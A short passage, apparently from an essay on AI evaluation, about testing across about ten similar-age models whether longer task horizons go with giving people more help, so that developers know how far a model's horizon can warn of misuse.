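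A trial of one model would still leave the common-cause argument unsettled. Researchers would have to repeat it with several models and check whether those with longer horizons gave people more help. Even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance with five models, but it would be fairly convincing with ten. The models should be close in age, so that general progress doesn't produce most of the correlation. Newer models would have replaced all ten by the time the researchers finished, but developers would know from the results how far to trust a new model's horizon as a warning of misuse.
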